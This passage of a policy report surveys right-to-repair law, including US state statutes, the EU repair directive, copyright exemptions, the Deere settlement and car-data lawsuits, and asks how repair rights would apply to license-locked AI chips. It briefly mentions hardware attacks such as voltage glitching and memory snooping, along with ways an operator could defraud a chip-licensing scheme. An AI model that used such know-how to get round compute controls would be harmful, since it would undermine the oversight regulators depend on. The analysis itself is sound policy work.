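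States also disagree about whether a maker can require its approval at the time of a repair. Texas lets makers require remote authorization or an internet connection before a part or tool will work, according to *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), an update from the Tech Care Association, a trade group for repair shops. Maryland's law, which covers only powered wheelchairs, requires software tools that work without either. A Texas shop with the right part and software may therefore be unable to finish a repair if the maker's server is down.

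All these rules concern restoring a machine to the condition its maker intended. They give little help to an owner who wants to install a different operating system, because makers have to supply tools only for repair. Colorado also doesn't require makers to publish their source code, the form of a program that people can read and edit.

### Thirteen states

By July 2026, 13 US states had enacted repair laws, according to Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a law firm's survey. Maine and Massachusetts cover only motor vehicles, while Maryland and Nevada cover only wheelchairs and similar mobility devices. The other nine cover consumer electronics:

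| State | Who can enforce the law | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney general and local prosecutors | Parts for products over $100 must stay available for seven years |
| Colorado | Private parties can sue | Limits parts pairing; also covers tractors and wheelchairs |
| Connecticut | Attorney general | Parts must stay available for three or five years, depending on price |
| Kansas | Attorney general | Takes effect in July 2027; court orders but no fines |
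| Minnesota | Attorney general | Fines of up to $25,000 per violation |
| New York | Attorney general; authorized repairers in limited cases | Fines of $500 per violation |
| Oregon | Attorney general, from July 2027 | Limits parts pairing; fines of up to $1,000 a day |
| Texas | Attorney general, after 30 days' notice | Makers can require remote authorization |
| Washington | Attorney general | Limits parts pairing |

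Washington's electronics law took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as Colorado's, and restricts the same three uses of pairing. Connecticut's followed on July 1 and Texas's on September 1. The Texas law gives makers up to a year after a device first goes on sale there to supply parts, tools and manuals, so a repair shop may not be able to get them for a new phone until the next model is out.

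Kansas and Texas also let makers avoid supplying anything by offering the customer a refund or a replacement. That may suit a customer with a broken phone, but it does nothing for an independent shop, and the old phone's working parts may go to waste.

The laws place some duties on repair shops too. In Connecticut, a shop without the maker's authorization must tell customers so in writing before it starts a repair, and must say whether it uses second-hand parts or parts from other companies. Oregon requires independent shops, but not owners repairing their own devices, to hold a recognized technical certificate if they want the maker's tools.

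### Europe's broader rule

The European Union's repair directive, Directive 2024/1799, has applied since July 31, 2026. It covers a list of consumer products, including washing machines, refrigerators, televisions, phones and tablets. If one of them breaks after its legal guarantee expires, the maker must still repair it if the customer asks, free or for a reasonable price. The maker can't refuse just because someone else has repaired the product before.

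The directive also bars makers from using contract terms, hardware or software to impede repairs, unless they have "legitimate and objective" reasons, which can include protecting intellectual property. Makers may not stop independent repairers from using second-hand parts, compatible parts from other companies or 3D-printed parts, as long as the parts meet legal requirements.

Oregon forbids parts pairing that has any of three listed results, whereas the EU's rule could cover any lock that hinders a repair. A timer that disabled a washing machine after three weeks in a repair shop would break the EU rule unless the maker could justify it. Trains are not on the directive's list of products, so it would not have helped the Polish railway in its dispute with Newag. The exception for justified locks weakens the rule, because a maker can argue that its lock protects customers from thieves or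 bad batteries. Each EU country writes the directive into its own law and sets its own penalties, so it may take years of court cases to settle which justifications are valid.

### Breaking the lock yourself

If a maker won't supply its software, an owner may try to break the lock. In the United States, doing so can violate copyright law even if nobody copies anything. Section 1201 of the copyright code, which Congress added in 1998, bans bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to a lock on the software in a tractor or a coffee machine.

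Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The Librarian exempted repairs to cars and tractors in 2015, to phones and home appliances in 2018, and to most consumer devices in 2021. In 2024 the Librarian added commercial kitchen equipment, such as fast-food ice cream machines. For game consoles, the exemption covers only the disc drive, and the repairer must restore the lock afterwards.

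These exemptions let people break a lock but not share the tools for doing so. Section 1201 separately bans making, selling or sharing tools designed mainly to break digital locks, and Congress gave the Librarian no power to lift that ban. A farmer may therefore unlock her own tractor but not sell her program or post it online for her neighbors. If 1,000 farmers' tractors have the same fault, each farmer would have to work out her own solution, and very few could. The ban also covers services, so a shop that unlocks customers' machines takes a legal risk.

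The Copyright Office opened its next round of exemptions in 2026. It plans to recommend renewing the exemption for repairing consumer devices, the Tech Care Association reports, and will accept comments on proposed new exemptions until December 7. Only Congress, however, can legalize the distribution of tools for breaking locks. State repair laws offer a way around this, because an owner who gets the software from the maker doesn't need to break the lock.

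### The case against John Deere

American farmers had complained about this kind of dependence for years. A modern tractor contains many small computers, and replacing one may require software to program it and pair it with the machine. Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors, produced the only software that could do every electronic repair on them. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, Deere gave the full version only to its authorized dealers. A farmer whose combine failed during the harvest might have to wait for a dealer's technician even if she had the part and knew how to fit it.

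In 2023, farm groups accepted voluntary agreements with four equipment makers, which promised to provide tools and repair materials. In return, the groups agreed not to support laws that would go further. In January 2025, the FTC and several states sued Deere, accusing it of illegally monopolizing repairs, raising farmers' costs and causing delays.

Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against suing Deere. He later explained in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) that the lawsuit had interrupted settlement talks. But the commission continued the case after he became chairman, and in June 2025 the judge refused Deere's request to dismiss it.

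Deere first settled a separate lawsuit by farmers, agreeing in April 2026 to pay $99 million. That case covered more than 200,000 farmers, according to Mondaq's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement And The Accelerating State Right-To-Repair Landscape*. The payment therefore averages less than

$$\frac{\$99{,}000{,}000}{200{,}000} = \$495$$

each, even before any legal fees. Deere also promised to make repair tools for its large farm machines available for ten years, and denied wrongdoing.

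The FTC and five states announced their own settlement on July 8, 2026. It has stronger terms but pays farmers nothing. For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent shops repair software equivalent to what its dealers get. The functions, which an appendix to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) sets out, include:

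- reading and clearing fault codes
- programming replacement electronic parts
- disabling and resetting electronic locks and immobilizers for a repair
- restarting a machine that has shut down because of a fault in its emissions controls
- reprogramming a machine without an internet connection.

Deere had to provide most of these at once and the rest, including the offline mode, by the end of 2026. Certain functions, however, have no fixed date because an unnamed company that makes engines for some Deere machines must approve them first. Deere has promised only to do its best to get that approval.

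The settlement also includes terms meant to keep Deere from evading it. Officials can consider what dealers pay and what farmers can afford when judging whether a price is fair, so Deere can't offer its software at a price that keeps farmers from using it. Deere must make new repair tools available to farmers once more than half of its US dealer locations have them. Dealers may not punish customers who do their own repairs, for example by refusing them financing. Deere must report on its progress every 60 days until it has released everything, and then once a year. If Deere breaks the terms, the court can extend them.

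404 Media considers these protections far better than those in the farmers' own settlement, partly because they define a fair price more clearly. But farmers still depend on software that Deere owns and licenses to them, and that checks who the user is. The settlement gives them no right to write a replacement or change how the tractor works.

It also leaves out Deere's construction machines. In May 2026 a Chicago landscaping company that has bought or leased about 50 of them filed a similar lawsuit, according to Equipment World's *Deere Sued for Construction Equipment Right to Repair* (2026). The company employs its own mechanics but says they can't do more than simple mechanical repairs without the dealers' software.

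Deere neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. It agreed to pay the five states $1 million for their costs, and a vice president called the settlement "good news for our customers," according to KGOU's *Oklahoma agriculture leaders praise FTC 'right to repair' settlement with John Deere* (2026). The settlement needed a judge's approval to become a court order, according to the National Agricultural Law Center, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July. Deere promised to follow the terms in the meantime.

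### Laws without enforcers

The FTC won these terms under antitrust law, after 18 months in court against a company with unusual power over its customers. State repair laws should be easier to use because they don't require proof of a monopoly. But as of late August 2026, Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) had found no state enforcing its new law, although legislators had introduced more than 50 repair bills in 22 states that year.

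Officials may have settled some complaints without publicity, and several of the laws were only months old. Oregon had also delayed its own enforcement. Its attorney general can act only on violations from July 1, 2027, two and a half years after the limits on pairing began to apply. A maker that then broke the law every day for a year would face a fine of up to

$$365 \times \$1{,}000 = \$365{,}000,$$

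which a large phone company could easily afford. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the maker to stop, which is probably the more serious threat.

Acme Revival, a private company that connects customers with repair technicians, filed Colorado's first right-to-repair lawsuits over electronics in the summer of 2026, according to Waste Dive. It sued Toast, which makes payment terminals for restaurants; Owl Labs, which makes cameras for meetings; and Blackmagic Design, which makes equipment for filmmakers. Acme says all three failed or refused to supply what it needed for repairs. It reports hundreds of requests to fix Toast's devices, for problems ranging from dead batteries to broken card readers. Toast declined to comment, and the other two did not respond to Waste Dive.

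The best-known test of Colorado's right-to-repair law comes from Acme, a company the state itself has sued, which doesn't help the repair movement. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser sues to protect consumers* (2025) describes the state's June 2025 lawsuit accusing Acme of defrauding dozens of customers. Acme allegedly charged $25 a day to store devices, often without clearly telling customers, and then sued those who didn't pay. These allegations have no bearing on whether Toast withheld parts.

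Koo (2026), in *Makers Of Meta Glasses Won't Provide Repair Parts, Suit Says*, reports that a Denver repair shop filed another lawsuit in September, against the makers of Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, over parts, software and technical documents. Private parties can bring such cases because Colorado treats a breach of its repair law as a deceptive trade practice. In Connecticut, Texas and Washington, a shop with the same complaint would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

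Some companies supply parts and manuals without being sued. The Tech Care Association found that Apple had listed parts for its new Mac mini, and that Google had posted manuals for its latest Pixel phones. It still advises shops to check what they can order before promising a repair, regardless of what the law entitles them to.

### Safety, secrets and stolen phones

Manufacturers say they restrict repairs to protect their customers. An Apple security manager told Oregon senators that the state's proposed limits on parts pairing would undermine security, safety and privacy, according to the Salem Reporter's *‘Right to repair’ bill passes Legislature, heads to Gov. Kotek*. Google, which also makes phones, supported the bill. This suggests that a phone maker can accept such limits, though Google may have had less to lose from them.

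The risks differ from part to part. A badly made battery can catch fire, and a tampered fingerprint reader might unlock a phone for a stranger. A genuine screen from an identical phone seems much less likely to endanger anyone. Colorado's exception for biometric sensors and Oregon's for overheating batteries address specific dangers and leave owners free to replace everything else. Both states also protect makers from liability for damage that an independent repairer causes, though Oregon still holds makers responsible for their own defective designs.

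Manufacturers also worry about having to reveal trade secrets. Colorado's law doesn't require them to disclose secrets such as source code, but they can't refuse to supply a repair tool by claiming that the tool itself is a secret. Oregon's law makes a similar distinction. A shop can use a program to calibrate a screen without learning how the program works.

In a 2021 report to Congress called *Nixing the Fix*, the FTC examined the industry's reasons for restricting repair. The FTC accepted that intellectual property rights matter but found many of the other justifications less persuasive, according to Faegre Drinker. That year it also adopted a policy to pursue illegal repair restrictions more actively. The policy was still in effect when the FTC settled with Deere, according to Mondaq's *Right To Repair*.

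Theft is a better reason for pairing. A thief who can't reactivate a stolen iPhone can still sell its screen and battery, but those parts would be worth much less if they didn't work in other phones. Pairing also blocks parts taken from phones that their owners sold for scrap, however. A maker could instead blacklist only parts from phones reported stolen. Oregon's and Colorado's limits on pairing have no explicit exception for stolen parts, so it isn't clear that even this would be legal.

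The security argument has since moved from phones to larger computers. Cisco and IBM supported a 2026 Colorado bill that would exempt some equipment used in critical infrastructure from the state's right-to-repair law, Thubron reports in *Colorado's landmark right-to-repair law faces pushback from tech giants*. The companies warned that wider access to repair tools could help attackers. Repair groups replied that restrictions don't automatically make a system safer, and that waiting for the manufacturer can keep a vital machine out of service for longer.

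How much a repair law weakens a lock depends on what the maker has to share. Publishing a manual shouldn't weaken a good signature lock, because an attacker would still lack the private key. Sharing software that can reset locks is riskier, because a thief could use it as easily as a mechanic. Colorado therefore lets makers of tractors and wheelchairs distribute such software through a secure system, and Deere can require an independent shop to have the owner's consent before using Deere's tools on a machine.

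## Would repair rights reach a locked AI chip?

A company with a data center full of locked AI chips could claim few of these rights, because most repair laws cover consumer products. Colorado's law is the main exception. Even there, the company could get help fixing a broken chip but would have no right to run one without a license.

### Which laws cover a data center

New York's statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 399-NN*, does not cover products that a manufacturer sells under a contract with a business or government, unless shops also sell them. A bank that buys ordinary laptops therefore has the same repair rights as a student, but a cloud company that orders 10,000 AI chips from the manufacturer has none under the statute.

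California's repair law covers a product only if it counts as an "electronic set," "appliance," "antenna" or "rotator" under the state's business code, according to the California Bureau of Household Goods and Services. The code describes electronic sets as things people normally use at home or in a home office. Oregon's law covers only "consumer electronic equipment." The EU directive lists servers, but it applies to goods that consumers have bought.

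Colorado's law covers almost any hardware that depends on digital electronics, and it counts a company as a manufacturer if it supplies "any individual, business, or other entity." The Colorado General Assembly excluded a long list of products, including medical devices, industrial machines and power distribution equipment, and has since added quantum computers to that list. The list does not include servers or AI chips by name, and the repair company iFixit described the law as covering "enterprise equipment" in *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections*. No court appears to have ruled on the point yet, though the lawsuit over Toast's restaurant payment terminals may lead to a first ruling.

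Minnesota's law is almost as broad, but it exempts information technology equipment "intended for use in critical infrastructure" (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Digital Fair Repair*).

| Law | Would it cover an AI chip in a data center? | What makers can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| New York | No, if makers sell it only under business or government contracts | Trade secrets; tools that override an owner's anti-theft settings without permission; circuit boards that could allow illegal cloning |
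| California | Almost certainly not | Trade secrets; source code; tools that bypass security without consent |
| Oregon | Almost certainly not | Tools that override an owner's security settings without permission |
| Minnesota | Yes, unless the maker intends it for critical infrastructure | Most trade secrets; tools that could compromise cybersecurity |
| Colorado | Probably | Source code; tools that override an owner's privacy or anti-theft settings |
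| EU directive | No, unless a consumer bought it | Whatever a maker can justify with "legitimate and objective" reasons |

The security exceptions vary more than the table shows. Colorado's covers protections "that the owner has set," such as a password against thieves. The owner doesn't set an operating-license lock, so a maker probably couldn't use this exception to withhold repair tools that affect such a lock. Minnesota's exception covers any cybersecurity tool that "could reasonably be used to compromise cybersecurity," which includes almost anything that can reset a lock.

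Colorado's limits on parts pairing might affect the license itself. The law defines pairing as using software to identify parts "through a unique identifier." In Petrie's firmware design, each license identifies one chip by its number. If Nvidia ran such a system and refused to license a working replacement chip, the owner could argue that Nvidia was using pairing to block a repair. The argument would fail if a government agency refused the license, because the law applies only to manufacturers. It would also be weaker against Petrie's later design, in which a license responds to a random number and doesn't need to identify a chip.

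### Colorado's fight over critical infrastructure

In 2026, Colorado nearly exempted information technology equipment intended for critical infrastructure from its right-to-repair law. Senate Bill 26-090, which Cisco and IBM supported, used a federal definition of critical infrastructure that covers any system so vital that losing it would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety.

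Supporters of the exemption argued that such equipment is unlike a phone or tractor. The Colorado Politics opinion article *‘Right to repair’ makes sense for Colorado consumers* (2026) warned that a faulty repair or unauthorized access to equipment that delivers electricity could cause failures that spread. The Consumer Technology Association (2026), whose members make electronics, also backed the exemption. TechNet and other industry groups that testified at the House hearing did too, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-090* (2026).

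Opponents objected mainly to the definition. Consumer Reports (2026) called it outdated and too broad, and iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole* pointed out that the bill named no particular products. The same model of network switch might serve a power station and a dentist's office. In Secure Repairs' *Open Letter To Colorado Senators*, a coalition of more than 400 security and IT professionals disputed the safety argument. Recyclers, repair groups and the National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small companies, also opposed the bill.

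Senators tried to narrow the exemption. The version in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-090* (2026) would have let the attorney general review a product's intended use and whether its maker sold it mainly under business or government contracts. But the product would have been presumed exempt until the review ended, and the bill set no deadline. AI chips would easily have met the contract test, so a manufacturer could have withheld repair tools for years while it waited for a decision.

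The Senate passed the bill 22–13 on April 16. Eleven days later a House committee rejected it 7–4, ending its progress for the year (Colorado General Assembly, *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair*, 2026). Colorado's law therefore still applies to business equipment, though the bill's supporters could use Minnesota's exemption as a model if they try again.

### Repairing a machine or changing it

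Much of the argument about locks and repair mixes up three things an owner might do:

| What the owner does | Example with a locked AI chip | What repair laws offer |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the machine to working order | Replaces a dead chip with an approved one | Parts, tools and manuals, if the law covers the machine |
| Changes what the machine can run | Installs firmware that has no usage meter | No help from the maker |
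| Escapes a legal restriction | Keeps the chip running after a regulator refuses a license | No protection |

New York draws the clearest line between repair and modification. Its statute defines repair as "any act needed to restore" equipment to fully working order, and modification as any alteration that is neither repair nor maintenance. The New York and Minnesota repair laws don't require makers to supply anything for modifications, but they don't forbid owners to make them. Colorado's law expressly doesn't authorize anyone to alter equipment so that it violates other state or federal laws.

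Copyright law has moved in the same direction. On September 1, 2026, a federal appeals court rejected an industry challenge to the exemption for repairing medical devices, ruling that using copyrighted software for such repairs is fair use (Weld, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*). The ruling concerned repair, so it gives less support to an owner who wants to change what a machine can do.

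An expired license is harder to classify. Suppose the key holder's server fails and a chip stops because no renewal arrives. The owner could say that a chip that doesn't compute is not in working order. The maker could answer that the chip isn't broken, because it stopped as designed. New York's definition doesn't settle which of them is right.

The Deere settlement offers a sensible model. Farmers will get software to restart a machine that has shut down because of a fault in its emissions controls, but they will get no right to remove those controls. A similar rule for AI chips could entitle owners to a prompt new license after a fault but keep the licensing requirement.

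### A case that nobody may open

Lawyers can distinguish an honest repair from tampering by asking what the owner meant to do, but a tamper sensor detects only that someone has opened the case. If the chip then erases its keys, it does so for a technician replacing a failed part as well as for a spy.

Designers could put the parts most likely to fail outside the sealed case, where repairers could reach them, but attackers could also exploit some of those parts, including the power circuits and memory. Gaasedelen broke into the Xbox One by interfering with its voltage, and TEE.fail read the traffic between a processor and its memory.

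A tamper-evident case would make repairs easier. A technician could open it in front of an inspector, fix the fault and have the inspector fit a new seal. That would be practical for a large data center with inspectors already on site, but a university with one server might wait weeks for a visit.

### Replacing a failed module

Consider a server with eight AI modules, each a sealed unit that costs $40,000. A voltage regulator worth $5 fails inside one of them.

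1. Opening the case would erase the module's keys, so the operator has to replace the whole unit.
2. The new module fits, but it starts with no allowance. It rejects the old module's license, which names a different chip.
3. If the hardware also limits connections, the other seven modules won't exchange data with the newcomer at full speed until the key holder adds it to their list.
4. The operator sends the key holder the new module's identity and proof of where it came from. The key holder approves it and stops renewing the old module's license.
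5. The new license arrives, and the server can return to full service.

Suppose the approval takes three days, and the server cannot work with only seven modules. The delay costs

$$8 \times 3 = 24$$

chip-days of work. In a data center with 10,000 chips, if 2% failed each year, there would be 200 such repairs and a loss of 4,800 chip-days. That is only about 0.13% of the year's capacity, and the operator could reduce it by keeping approved spares. A laboratory that owned just one server would lose all its computing power for three days each time.

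The key holder also has to decide whether the old module is really dead. A dishonest operator could report working modules as broken, get licenses for the replacements and run both. Short licenses limit this fraud, because the module that the operator reported broken soon stops. If the operator made 200 false reports a year and each old license had six months left, about

$$200 \times 0.5 = 100$$

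extra chips would be running at any time. With one week left on each license, there would be about four.

Second-hand modules create a more direct conflict. A repair shop might save a customer thousands of dollars by using a working module from a scrapped server, but the lock cannot distinguish that module from one a smuggler bought through a shell company. The shop would need records of every previous owner, which an honest seller may not have kept.

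New York's exception for circuit boards that could allow illegal cloning might also limit access to parts for locked chips. If a board contains a chip's identity key, someone who copied the key could make an unapproved chip pass as an approved one. A maker might therefore argue that it needn't supply the board, even to a customer whose equipment the law otherwise covers.

### The cases about cars

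No court appears to have decided how repair rights apply to a locked AI chip. The closest cases concern cars, whose makers also argue that wider access would let in attackers.

Many new cars send fault codes and other data to their makers over the cellular network, and an independent mechanic may need the maker's permission to communicate with the car's computers. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) estimates that mechanics typically spend 1.25 hours buying, downloading and waiting for the maker's software on each repair that needs it. In its survey, 88% of mechanics had turned away work in the past year because they lacked the right software. All three authors work for groups that campaign for repair rights, and mechanics with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Still, the survey suggests that approval systems can cause delays and lost work even when the maker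 rarely refuses anyone.

*Closing Shop* also repeats a warning that carmakers could use the cellular connection to check replacement parts. A mechanic could fit a working part and then find that the maker had remotely blocked it from running, so car parts would in effect need an operating license.

Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 to give car owners and independent repair shops more control. Under the law, access to a car's diagnostic system must "not require any authorization" by the manufacturer, and cars that transmit data must have a standardized, open platform. Automakers sued, arguing that the federal vehicle safety act overrides the state law. In February 2025 a judge ruled against them, finding they had not proved that the law obstructed the purposes of Congress, according to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025). Their trade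 association said the decision would create security risks for customers and their vehicles, WBUR (2025) reports.

The automakers' appeal reached the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, on February 3, 2026. *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026) reports that one judge said she was "troubled" by parts of the Massachusetts law and that the court urged the two sides to look for a technical solution. Three weeks later, the state's attorney general refused mediation, saying it would likely be "unproductive and dilatory." The court had not ruled by August 24, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026), and it appears not to have ruled since.

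Maine voters passed a law in 2023 that tried to answer the security objection by putting an independent entity, rather than the automakers, in charge of access. The automakers sued in January 2025, arguing in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Complaint* that they couldn't comply because no such entity existed. They also warned that weak or missing access controls could be "disastrous," according to The Maine Wire (2025).

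In January 2026, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a bill to change the law because she thought it would let manufacturers control access to the data, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Maine’s Right to Repair Working Group Returns to Committee* (2026). In April she signed another version, which creates a commission to oversee compliance and gives automakers until September 1, 2027, to provide the platform. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to S.P. 899, L.D. 2211* would exclude vehicles used mainly for business, so here too commercial owners could lose rights that consumers keep. In August the automakers told the court they would continue their lawsuit and file a new complaint by October 2.

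The automakers have a reasonable point about access controls, since a car that accepted commands from anyone would be dangerous. But somebody other than the maker can check who is sending the commands. Maine has chosen that approach, and putting it into practice will have taken almost four years if everyone meets the new deadline. An independent body to approve AI-chip repairs might take as long to set up, so a government that wanted one would need to have it ready before the locks came into force.

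Congress has been more cautious. The REPAIR Act, introduced in February 2025, would have given car owners and their chosen repair shops the same data as dealers, including data that cars transmit wirelessly. In May 2026 a House committee approved a weaker version as part of a larger vehicle bill. Bigelow and Wilson explain that this version drops access to the wireless data and mainly writes existing industry agreements into law, which the FTC would enforce. The House does not appear to have voted on the bill since, and it will die unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January 2027.

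### Could a lock allow repairs?

Governments could give independent shops repair licenses. A licensed shop could test a module, enroll a replacement and ask the key holder to cancel the old one. Oregon's technical certificates and Colorado's secure release of tractor software are precedents. The danger is that a dishonest or hacked shop could enroll smuggled chips. If 200 shops each had a 1% chance per year of being compromised, the chance of at least one failure would be

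$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87,$$

or 87%. A quota would limit the damage. At 20 replacements a month, one bad shop could approve 240 chips a year, so an attacker who wanted 10,000 would need about 42 shops. But a low quota would also hold up honest repairs when a batch of faulty modules failed together.

A repair shop might not need a license to test a chip. Under the RAND proposal that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip could run at 1% of its normal performance. A technician could then confirm that a module starts and communicates, although some faults appear only when a chip is hot and under heavy load.

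Owners could also pair many replacement parts without asking the maker. The server would accept the new part, record the change and keep running. New York already requires makers to provide repair tools that work without further authorization. Letting owners pair parts is a good solution for fans, power supplies and network cards. It can't cover the AI chip, because an owner who could approve any chip could approve a smuggled one. It also wouldn't help much if the maker sealed the failed part inside the same case as the chip.

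The maker could publish a list of every condition that stops the chip and have the chip report which one had occurred. A technician would then at least know whether to replace a part or request a license, unlike the Polish workshop, which couldn't learn why its trains wouldn't start. However, knowing the reason wouldn't be enough to restart the machine, and precise details of the tamper sensors could help an attacker avoid them.

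Another approach is to confine locks to a narrow class of chips, leaving phones, laptops and gaming cards under ordinary repair law. The class should depend on measurable features, such as computing speed and memory. An exemption based on intended use would have the same problem as Colorado's bill, because a maker could claim that almost anything was for critical infrastructure. But a technical limit would need regular revision, and it would still cover old chips unless the law provided a way to retire their locks. A university that bought a ten-year-old AI server cheaply would get a locked machine, even if an ordinary computer had become just as powerful.

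Finally, Congress could override state repair laws. The automakers have to persuade a court that a general safety statute implicitly overrides the Massachusetts law, whereas a chip-licensing act could override such laws explicitly. The Chip Security Act gives a maker little reason to withhold repair tools, but Foster's planned licensing bill could conflict with state repair laws. If it did, Colorado's and New York's laws would already yield to it, because neither requires makers to supply anything in violation of federal law.

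A broad override would remove far more repair rights than protecting the lock requires. It could end an owner's right to a manual or a replacement fan, and manufacturers would have strong reason to lobby for it. Congress could instead override state law only where a repair tool would disable the lock, and require makers to share everything else with independent shops on the terms they give their own technicians. The maker would still decide first which tools were too dangerous to share. A shop that disagreed would have to wait for a regulator or go to court, and its customer's server would sit unused in the meantime.
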